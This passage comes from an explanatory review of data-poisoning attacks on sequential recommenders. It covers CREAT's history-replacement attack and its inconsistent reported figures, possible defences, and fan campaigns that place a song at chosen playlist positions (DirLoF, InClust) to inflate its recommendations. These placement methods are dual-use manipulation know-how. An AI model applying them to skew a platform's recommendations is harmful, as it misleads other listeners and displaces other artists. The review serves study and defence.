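| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.0128 | 0.1065 (popular items) | 0.1492 |
| Amazon beauty | NARM | 0.0033 | 0.0751 (SSLAttack) | 0.1504 |
| Amazon beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.0000 | 0.0109 (SSLAttack) | 0.2601 |
| MovieLens-20M | NARM | 0.0215 | 0.2207 (popular items) | 0.3041 |
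| MovieLens-20M | BERT4Rec | 0.0046 | 0.2431 (popular items) | 0.2628 |

CREAT's most striking result was with BERT4Rec on the beauty data, where it moved the target from almost no users' top-ten lists to 26% of them. The best other attack reached about 1%. With the same model on MovieLens-20M, CREAT beat the simple attack with popular items by only 8%, and its lead was between 3% and 8% on every metric, although Su and colleagues say that it outperforms the best alternatives by over 20% on all metrics.

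These figures are better evidence of poisoning than INFAttack's. The attacker altered at most 10% of histories, so when 26% of users receive the target, at least 16% of all users receive it without their histories having been changed. The targets also seem to have competed with far more than 100 other items. Before the attack on BERT4Rec, the average of one divided by the target's rank was 0.0022 on the beauty data, but with only 101 candidates it could not have been lower than 1/101, or 0.0099.

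The comparison with other attacks is less fair. One of them, the 2022 attack by Yue and colleagues, replaces items with similar ones and was not designed to work through retraining. CREAT adds the target itself, up to 2,236 times on the beauty data, where the average item has about 16 interactions, based on totals in *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* by Qin, Li and colleagues. Putting the target into a tenth of all histories could make it one of the most common items in the shop, whatever positions the attacker chose. A more useful baseline would have put the target at random positions in the same histories.

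### Ablation figures that don't match

The closest thing to that baseline is an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Its figures for the full attack differ greatly from the main results, although both are labelled HR@10 for the same models and datasets.

| Dataset | Model | CREAT, main results | CREAT, ablation | Ablation without the two placement rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
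| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.1428 | 0.0157 | 0.0025 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.1492 | 0.0186 | 0.0053 |
| Amazon beauty | NARM | 0.1504 | 0.5633 | 0.5051 |
| Amazon beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.2601 | 0.6885 | 0.5044 |

Su and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using targets of different popularity would not account for it, because the ablation figures on MovieLens-1M are lower than CREAT's results for unpopular targets elsewhere in the paper, and those on the beauty data are higher than its results for popular ones. Swapping the two datasets' figures doesn't remove the mismatch either. With NARM on MovieLens-1M, the full attack even scores lower in the ablation than no attack does in the main results (0.0157 against 0.0174). The two sets of experiments must have used different setups, or one of them contains errors.

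If the ablation is at least internally consistent, it suggests that careful placement matters a lot on MovieLens-1M and much less on the beauty data. Without either placement reward, the attack kept 16% to 28% of its effect on MovieLens-1M but 73% to 90% on the beauty data. Much of the effect on the beauty data may therefore come from the number of insertions. The stealth constraint also lowered the hit ratio by 8% to 42%.

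The results by popularity are also hard to explain. CREAT promoted unpopular items much better than the older replacement attacks, reaching 0.1999 with BERT4Rec on the beauty data, where both of those attacks scored zero. With NARM on the same data, it reached only 0.0102 for unpopular items, against 0.1504 for items of medium popularity. But if more than 2,000 histories gained the target in both cases, both kinds of item should have ended up with nearly the same number of interactions. Retraining may have continued from the clean model's parameters, which would still favour the better-known item, or the attack may have altered fewer histories than the limit allowed.

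### A tenth of all users

Su and colleagues object that fake-profile attacks need large-scale access to accounts, but they let CREAT alter 10% of histories, according to their appendix. The table compares the resulting numbers with the usual 1% for fake accounts.

| Dataset | Real users touched by CREAT | Most replacements | Fake accounts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 604 | 1,208 | 60 |
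| Amazon beauty | 2,236 | 2,236 | 224 |
| MovieLens-20M | 13,849 | 27,698 | 1,385 |

CREAT therefore needs access to ten times as many accounts, and they must belong to other people. But on the two film datasets, it replaces fewer interactions than fake accounts with histories of average length would add. On the beauty dataset, where histories are short, 224 fake accounts would add about 2,000 interactions, roughly as many as CREAT replaces.

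*AlignPoison* reports tests in which synthetic histories made up 1% of the training data and the attacker needed no access to any real account. In a crude version, each synthetic history contained random items, then a popular "trigger" item, then the target. Even this raised the target's hit ratio by 43 percentage points on one dataset of Amazon products. That figure covers only histories that end with the trigger, so it isn't comparable with CREAT's average over all users.

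Ten per cent of users is also more than 100 times the share that the VKontakte extensions reached and about twice the share exposed by the stolen Taobao passwords. The paper reports no experiment with 1% or 0.1% of histories, so it doesn't show whether CREAT could work at a more plausible scale.

### How stealthy the edits are

Su and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that CREAT is hard to detect. The altered histories overlap with the originals in a two-dimensional plot of the model's representations. Ordinary accuracy falls less than it does under other attacks. The attack also keeps more of its effect when the operator uses the adversarial training from the 2022 paper.

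None of this covers the target item, which could gain more than 2,000 buyers on the beauty data. An operator that keeps old copies of its statistics would also find that past sales had changed. The attack would be even easier to spot on the film data, because CREAT may insert the target twice into one history, while MovieLens stores only one rating per user for each film.

The test with adversarial training is hard to interpret. CREAT's hit ratio under the defence was 0.0825 with NARM and 0.0787 with BERT4Rec, which the paper reports as falls of 27% and 26%. Those percentages imply hit ratios of about 0.113 and 0.107 without the defence, but neither figure appears in the main results, and the appendix does not name the dataset. The 2022 attack's hit ratio fell more, by 39% with NARM and 51% with BERT4Rec.

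On this basis, Su and colleagues conclude that "there are currently no effective defenses" against such attacks, but nobody has tested most of the candidate defences. They tried only adversarial training, which was designed for histories altered after training. Mao and colleagues list detectors that analyse the order of users' actions or spread suspicion through the graph of users and items, but nobody has tested CREAT against them.

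Qin and colleagues published DITaR, a defence against false entries that replace genuine ones in real users' histories, in the same conference proceedings as CREAT. DITaR learns one representation of each history from patterns of choices and another from descriptions of the items, then flags entries where the two conflict or that break the usual patterns. It estimates which flagged entries harm the model's accuracy and partly reverses the training on those, without a full retraining. In one test, Qin and colleagues altered the histories of 30% of users by repeating items, substituting unrelated ones and changing the order. With SASRec on the beauty data, the corrected model ranked the real next choice in its top ten for 33.6% of users, the same as a model trained on clean data.

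The simulated edits did not promote any particular item, so this doesn't show that DITaR would stop CREAT. DITaR's second step could even be a weakness, because it leaves flagged entries alone if they don't harm accuracy, and an attack can promote a product while barely affecting accuracy.

A check on which items normally occur together may be more promising. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) use outside data to find items that don't fit the rest of a user's history, then delete or replace them before a language model makes its recommendations. They designed this for models that are already trained, but an operator could apply the same check to training histories. CREAT's first reward favours positions where the target is out of place, which is the kind of mismatch this check is designed to detect. The outside data would be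 important, because a poisoned log contains the target next to thousands of unrelated items.

An attacker could respond by choosing items that do fit. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes appending items that often occur together with the target. For example, an attacker promoting running headphones would add other sports headphones instead of a smart speaker. The researchers altered 1% of users' histories, which was 60 on MovieLens-1M and 402 on a version of the beauty data. They say the attacker has no training data, but the method needs historical logs to count which items occur together. It also gives up CREAT's aim of connecting the target with people who have shown no interest in anything like it.

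### Who could make these replacements

Yue and colleagues list malware, forged requests and tampering with web pages as ways to alter a user's history, but they simulated the edits. Qin and colleagues later cite this paper as evidence that attackers can manipulate real histories, although Yue's paper assumed this access and did not demonstrate it. The only documented replacement was of a visitor's latest search on Amazon.

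The 2022 attack is feasible if a service keeps the history on the user's own device, as Amazon once did with recently viewed products. Malware could then rewrite one entry before the browser sends it. This wouldn't change the service's training log, but the attack doesn't require that.

CREAT requires more, because it has to replace an old entry in the training log with the target, in the same position. Even someone who controls an account may be unable to remove an entry from the log, and new entries normally go at the end. At best, such an attacker could delete the latest item and add the target, but Su and colleagues didn't test CREAT with that restriction. Inserting an item further back requires write access to the stored log, which an employee or an intruder in the company's systems might have. Such a person would have little reason to limit the attack to 10% of users or two entries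 each.

Playlists are an exception, because their owners can remove a song and put another in the same position without breaking into anything.

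## Listeners who edit their own playlists to promote a song

Anyone who owns a playlist can put a song anywhere in it, and streaming services train recommenders on the playlists their users make. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how a group of fans could use this to promote a little-known artist. Each fan adds one song by the artist to a playlist they already own and changes nothing else. The fans agree on the song and a rule for where to place it, hoping the service will start recommending it to other listeners.

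Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call this coordinated playlist editing algorithmic collective action, a term Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2023 for users coordinating changes to their own data to steer a model. It is also interaction modification, because the group adds entries to existing records. The edit budget equals the number of playlists the group controls.

### A model that continues playlists

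The recommender in the study takes the first few songs of a playlist and suggests songs to come next. Deezer, a large music streaming service, published the model after deploying it to all its users.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns a list of numbers $h_s$ for each song $s$, based on which songs appear in which playlists but not on their order. In the second, it learns to combine the songs of a playlist $p$ into a single list of numbers $h_p$, using a transformer, a neural network that weighs the songs and takes account of their order. The model scores each possible next song by the inner product $\langle h_s, h_p \rangle$ and recommends the songs with the highest scores.

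The second stage of training works through every playlist one position at a time. At each position, the model takes the songs so far as context and learns to score the later songs higher and other songs lower. The first stage ignores order, so moving a song within a playlist changes only what the model learns in the second stage.

### Choosing where to put the song

The reasoning behind the strategies starts from a simpler recommender, which counts the songs that have followed a given context and recommends the $K$ most common. A song that makes the top $K$, even narrowly, is recommended every time the context comes up, and other songs are not recommended at all. The group therefore gains most by concentrating its insertions in contexts where they will move the song into the top $K$.

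Suppose 10,000 playlists contain the same context, and 100 of them belong to fans, one each. If all the fans put the target song straight after that context, it follows the context 1% of the time. If they don't coordinate and each picks a random position in a 50-song playlist, only about two put the song there, so the share is divided by the playlist length and falls to 0.02%.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner propose two ways to choose the position. Suppose a fan's playlist is A, B, C, D, and that across the service, song A appears in 5,000 playlists, B in 12,000, C in 3 and D in 900.

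The first strategy, DirLoF, puts the target T straight after C, the rarest song, which gives A, B, C, T, D. Only three playlists contain C, so at most three different songs come straight after it, and T is now one of them. A counting recommender with a top-ten list is therefore certain to suggest T after C. If T were placed after B instead, it would compete with the songs that follow B in 12,000 playlists.

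The second strategy, InClust, starts with the song that appears most often in the group's own playlists. If that is B, every fan who has B puts T just before it, which gives A, T, B, C, D. The model has learned which contexts lead to B, and T now follows those contexts too. The group then repeats this with the most common song in its remaining playlists until it has used them all. A hybrid strategy uses InClust for songs that appear in at least ten of the group's playlists and DirLoF for the rest.

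Counting can't fully explain why DirLoF works. Nearly half of the songs in the study's data appear in only one playlist. If C is one of these, no stranger's playlist contains it, so no stranger could be recommended T for having C. The neural model must be carrying the association over to other contexts it represents similarly.

### What the group needs to know

The group doesn't need to know the model's parameters or design details, or to query the model. InClust uses only the group's own playlists. DirLoF also requires an estimate of how common each song is across the service, because a song that appears once in the group's playlists could be an obscure recording or a hit.

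Rough estimates are enough. The table shows how much of DirLoF's amplification, a measure of its success, survived when the group had less information.

| Source of the song counts | Share of full-information amplification |
|---|---|
| 1% of the training playlists | About 30% |
| 10% of the training playlists | Over 50% |
| Stream counts from Spotify's website | Over 80% |

The stream counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, so up-to-date counts might work even better. A fan group needs only these public totals, which is far less information than the attacks on LightGCN and sequential recommenders required, since those attackers had to read individual users' histories.

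The strategies assume that the model uses the order of songs in a playlist, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested them only on Deezer's model. If a recommender ignored order, where listeners placed the song would make no difference.

### Results on a million playlists

The Spotify Million Playlist Dataset contains US users' playlists, which average 66 songs each. The researchers trained the model on 980,000 of them and tested it on 10,000 others. The playlists of the group promoting the song were a random sample of between 10 and 20,000, and the song did not yet appear in the data. Nobody altered the test playlists, so the results measure only the effect of training.

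For each test playlist, the model received the first one to ten songs and recommended as many songs as remained in the playlist. These lists were long, averaging about 60 songs.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner define amplification as

$$\mathrm{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of playlists that the group alters and $S(\alpha)$ is the share of test playlists for which the model then recommends the target. $S(0)$ is zero for a new song. An amplification of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data.

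The researchers compared their strategies with two simpler ones, in which each fan puts the song at a random position or at the end of a playlist. For groups with 0.1% of playlists or fewer, neither simpler strategy produced any recommendations. Adding a song to a playlist normally puts it at the end, so a small group whose members just press "add" would get it no recommendations.

The next table converts the reported amplification into test playlists.

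| Song | Share of training playlists | Approximate number | Amplification | Test playlists reached, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, DirLoF | 0.025% | 245 | Up to 25 | Up to 62 |
| Average song, no campaign | 0.025% | 245 | About 0.6 | 1 or 2 |
| Target, InClust | 2% | 20,000 | About 10 | 2,000 |
| Typical song, no campaign | 2% | 20,000 | 1.8 | 360 |

Different versions of the paper's abstract give the best result as 25 times or 40 times. Both figures describe the same outcome, shown in the first two rows. The target's share of recommendations was 25 times its share of the training data. It received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in training. The second ratio is higher because the model rarely recommends such songs. The paper's closing discussion gives 25, rather than 40, as the ratio to similar songs.

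The size of the group is less clear. The introduction attributes the 25-fold amplification to as few as 60 playlists, or 0.006% of the training data, which fits the abstract's "less than 0.01%". The results section gives 0.025%, which is about 245 playlists. With 60 playlists, a 25-fold amplification would still put the song in only about 15 of the 10,000 test lists.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give the example of an artist whose 10,000 streams earn $40, and say that an amplification of 25 would raise those earnings to $1,000. That doesn't follow, because amplification compares recommendations with training data, not an artist's streams before and after. And many listeners will skip a song recommended in a list of 60.

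The study treats each playlist as a separate user, so its results show the effect of 60 playlists, which one enthusiastic listener might own, rather than 60 people. The playlists were also chosen at random, whereas real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists. That similarity could help InClust, which relies on songs that group members share, but it might also limit the range of listeners the song reaches.

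The study includes no fake accounts either, so it doesn't show that existing playlists work better than new ones in which T follows rare songs.

### Who loses recommendations

If the length of each list is fixed, every recommendation of the target displaces another song. When the group controlled 1% of playlists, songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations, and a few songs similar to the target gained some. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that no artist lost disproportionately. Even with the largest group, the target took only about 2,000 of the roughly 600,000 places in the 10,000 test lists, or 0.3%. But the paper reports averages over songs of similar frequency, which might not reveal whether an obscure song lost its only recommendation.

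Fans also get recommendations from the altered model. To measure the effect on them, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner gave the model the songs before the insertion point in a fan's playlist and compared its suggestions with the songs that originally came after it. The model's accuracy, measured by NDCG, was 0.35 both without a campaign and with InClust. About 80% of the top 50 suggestions stayed the same, with little variation between strategies. They attribute most of the change to the ordinary instability of such lists, citing 2022 experiments by Oh and colleagues.

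The platform's recommendations lost almost no accuracy. Even with a large group, NDCG fell by less than 0.0008, about a fifteenth of the loss that would occur if every recommendation of the promoted song replaced a correct one. Many malicious attacks also reduce accuracy very little, including the fake-account attacks in the SemanticShield tests, so the small loss does not make the playlist strategy unusual.

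### Real accounts, willing owners

The playlist study uses the technique of poisoning without the malicious intent usually associated with it. The accounts are real, their owners agree to take part, and the service invites users to make edits like these. But the group changes training data to steer the model's behavior, which fits NIST's definition of data poisoning. An attacker who hijacked the accounts, or a seller who paid their owners, could produce the same playlists, and the model would learn the same thing from them.

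Listeners who edit their own playlists agree to the change, which avoids the most obvious objection to malware and stolen passwords, that they wrong the account owner. But this only partly settles whether the practice is legitimate, because the other listeners whose recommendations change and the artists who lose a place haven't consented. They also have no say in the service's own choices, including its sale of promotion to artists who can pay.

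It is harder to decide whether the edits are honest. A fan who adds a song is telling the truth if they like it. But the model also uses the song's position in the playlist to learn which songs go well together, and DirLoF puts the song after C because C is rare, whether or not the two suit each other.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that such campaigns need not be adversarial. Platforms struggle to recommend new songs because they have no data on who likes them, and a group of committed fans provides some. If listeners enjoy the song, the platform benefits too. The researchers calculated that the platform's recommendations would be clearly more accurate if every recommendation of the song counted as correct, but they did not test this with listeners. Fans also want good recommendations for themselves, so they have reason to choose edits that do little damage.

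This argument is stronger for the decision to add the song than for the choice of position. Fans' support for a new artist is useful evidence, but small groups would gain nothing from a model that learned from it in the ordinary way, as the tests with random and final positions showed. The amplification comes from placing the song where little evidence contradicts it.

Another argument for the practice is fairness. In the study's data, 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations, and an unknown artist's usual remedy is to pay for promotion. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, presents collective action as a way for people who can't change a system directly to put pressure on it from outside. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, object to the usual language of attackers and defenders because it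 implies that the system is good for everyone and worth defending, though they don't claim that all collective action is beneficial.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) makes a mathematical case for collective action. In its model, the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in its data, so it can lose a minority's tastes completely and show the minority popular items instead. If enough mainstream users deliberately boost one niche item, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. The boost must not be so large that the recommender treats the mainstream users as part of the minority. Under the right conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform can also gain, from better matches or from more activity.

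They tested the idea on reading histories from Goodreads, a book-reviewing site. The helpers were 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books. Each added to their history one of ten niche titles and between one and seven other books by niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. But it is hard to imagine a campaign recruiting that share of mainstream readers, and it would be very different from one with 60 playlists.

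Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what was recommended to other people.

### Several groups at once

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied one group acting alone and left competition between groups to later work. If the method became popular, fans of many different artists would use it on the same model.

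Karan and colleagues simulated two groups of users on MovieLens 100K, with matrix factorisation as the recommender. Each group had 10, 20 or 50 of the dataset's 943 users, and its members changed their ratings of ten films to the highest or lowest score. Two groups that promoted different sets of films helped each other, and so did two groups that demoted films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when their tastes were very different. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

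These results are only a rough guide to playlists because the targets were films that the group's members already rated highly, while the playlist study promoted a song that was in nobody's playlist. How much rival fan groups interfere with each other might depend on their strategy. Groups using DirLoF would rarely choose the same rare song as an anchor, but groups using InClust would often choose the same hits and compete for the same contexts.

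The same paper found more severe conflicts between groups trying to influence a language model that sorted CVs by occupation. Each group inserted a chosen character throughout its CVs so that the model would link the character to a particular job. A group that succeeded nearly every time alone could see its success rate fall to about 25% when another group was active. Some clashes were accidental. In one test, two groups used different rare characters, but the software that prepares text for the model treated them as identical.

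Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, derived a guarantee for a group in this position. For an ideal classifier, the first group's success rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1} P_2 \Delta_2 - \frac{1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}{\alpha_1} P_0 \Delta_0.$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two groups' shares of the data. $P_2$ is how often the first group's signal appears in the second group's data, and $\Delta_2$ is how strongly those cases favour a different answer. $P_0$ and $\Delta_0$ are the same quantities for everyone else. The middle term lowers the guarantee by 20 percentage points if the second group is twice as large as the first, a tenth of its data contains the signal, and all of those cases favour a different answer.

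The second group can also be members of the first who get the instructions wrong. In tests on CVs, a group with 0.25% of the data in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group with 0.5% in which 40% did. Fans using DirLoF could easily make mistakes, since each has to find the rarest song in their own playlist.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to any number of groups. Each group can calculate its own guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others, and the guarantee depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align. Both sets of guarantees are for classifiers, which choose one answer for each case. They don't carry over directly to a recommender, because its list has room for several promoted songs.

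### Stars and professional promoters

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner intended the method for unknown artists, but famous ones can organise far more people. Their fans would reach many more playlists in total, though each edited playlist would have less effect. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's results, increasing the number of edited playlists from about 245 to 20,000 reduced the amplification from 25 to 10 but raised the number of test playlists reached from 62 to 2,000.

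*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how such organisation works among fans of Chinese and Korean pop music. From 2021 to 2023, the researchers followed 43 leading fans in China, who ran clubs with over 100,000 followers each and could mobilise millions of people. The leaders worked out by trial and error what a platform rewards, borrowed from rival clubs' tutorials, and told ordinary members what to do. The members had no say in the strategy. They did consent to follow instructions, but a few organisers chose the goal.

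The fans also believed that brands choose which celebrities to pay partly by their social media figures. In response, the social network Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list in 2020 so that they wouldn't crowd out news. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols' rankings.

A commercial promoter might not need fans. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that someone who owns many playlists could use similar strategies for private gain, and that this could threaten the system. A record label or professional playlist curator with the same song counts could apply DirLoF in an afternoon.

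The platform could look for songs that it recommends far more often than their frequency in playlists would predict. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner made this comparison for the Spotify data and found no sign that any artist had used the strategy by the time the data was collected. The check would flag a fan campaign and a label's campaign alike, and more general protections wouldn't distinguish between them either. One such protection is differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. Battiloro and colleagues cite research in which it made collective action less successful.
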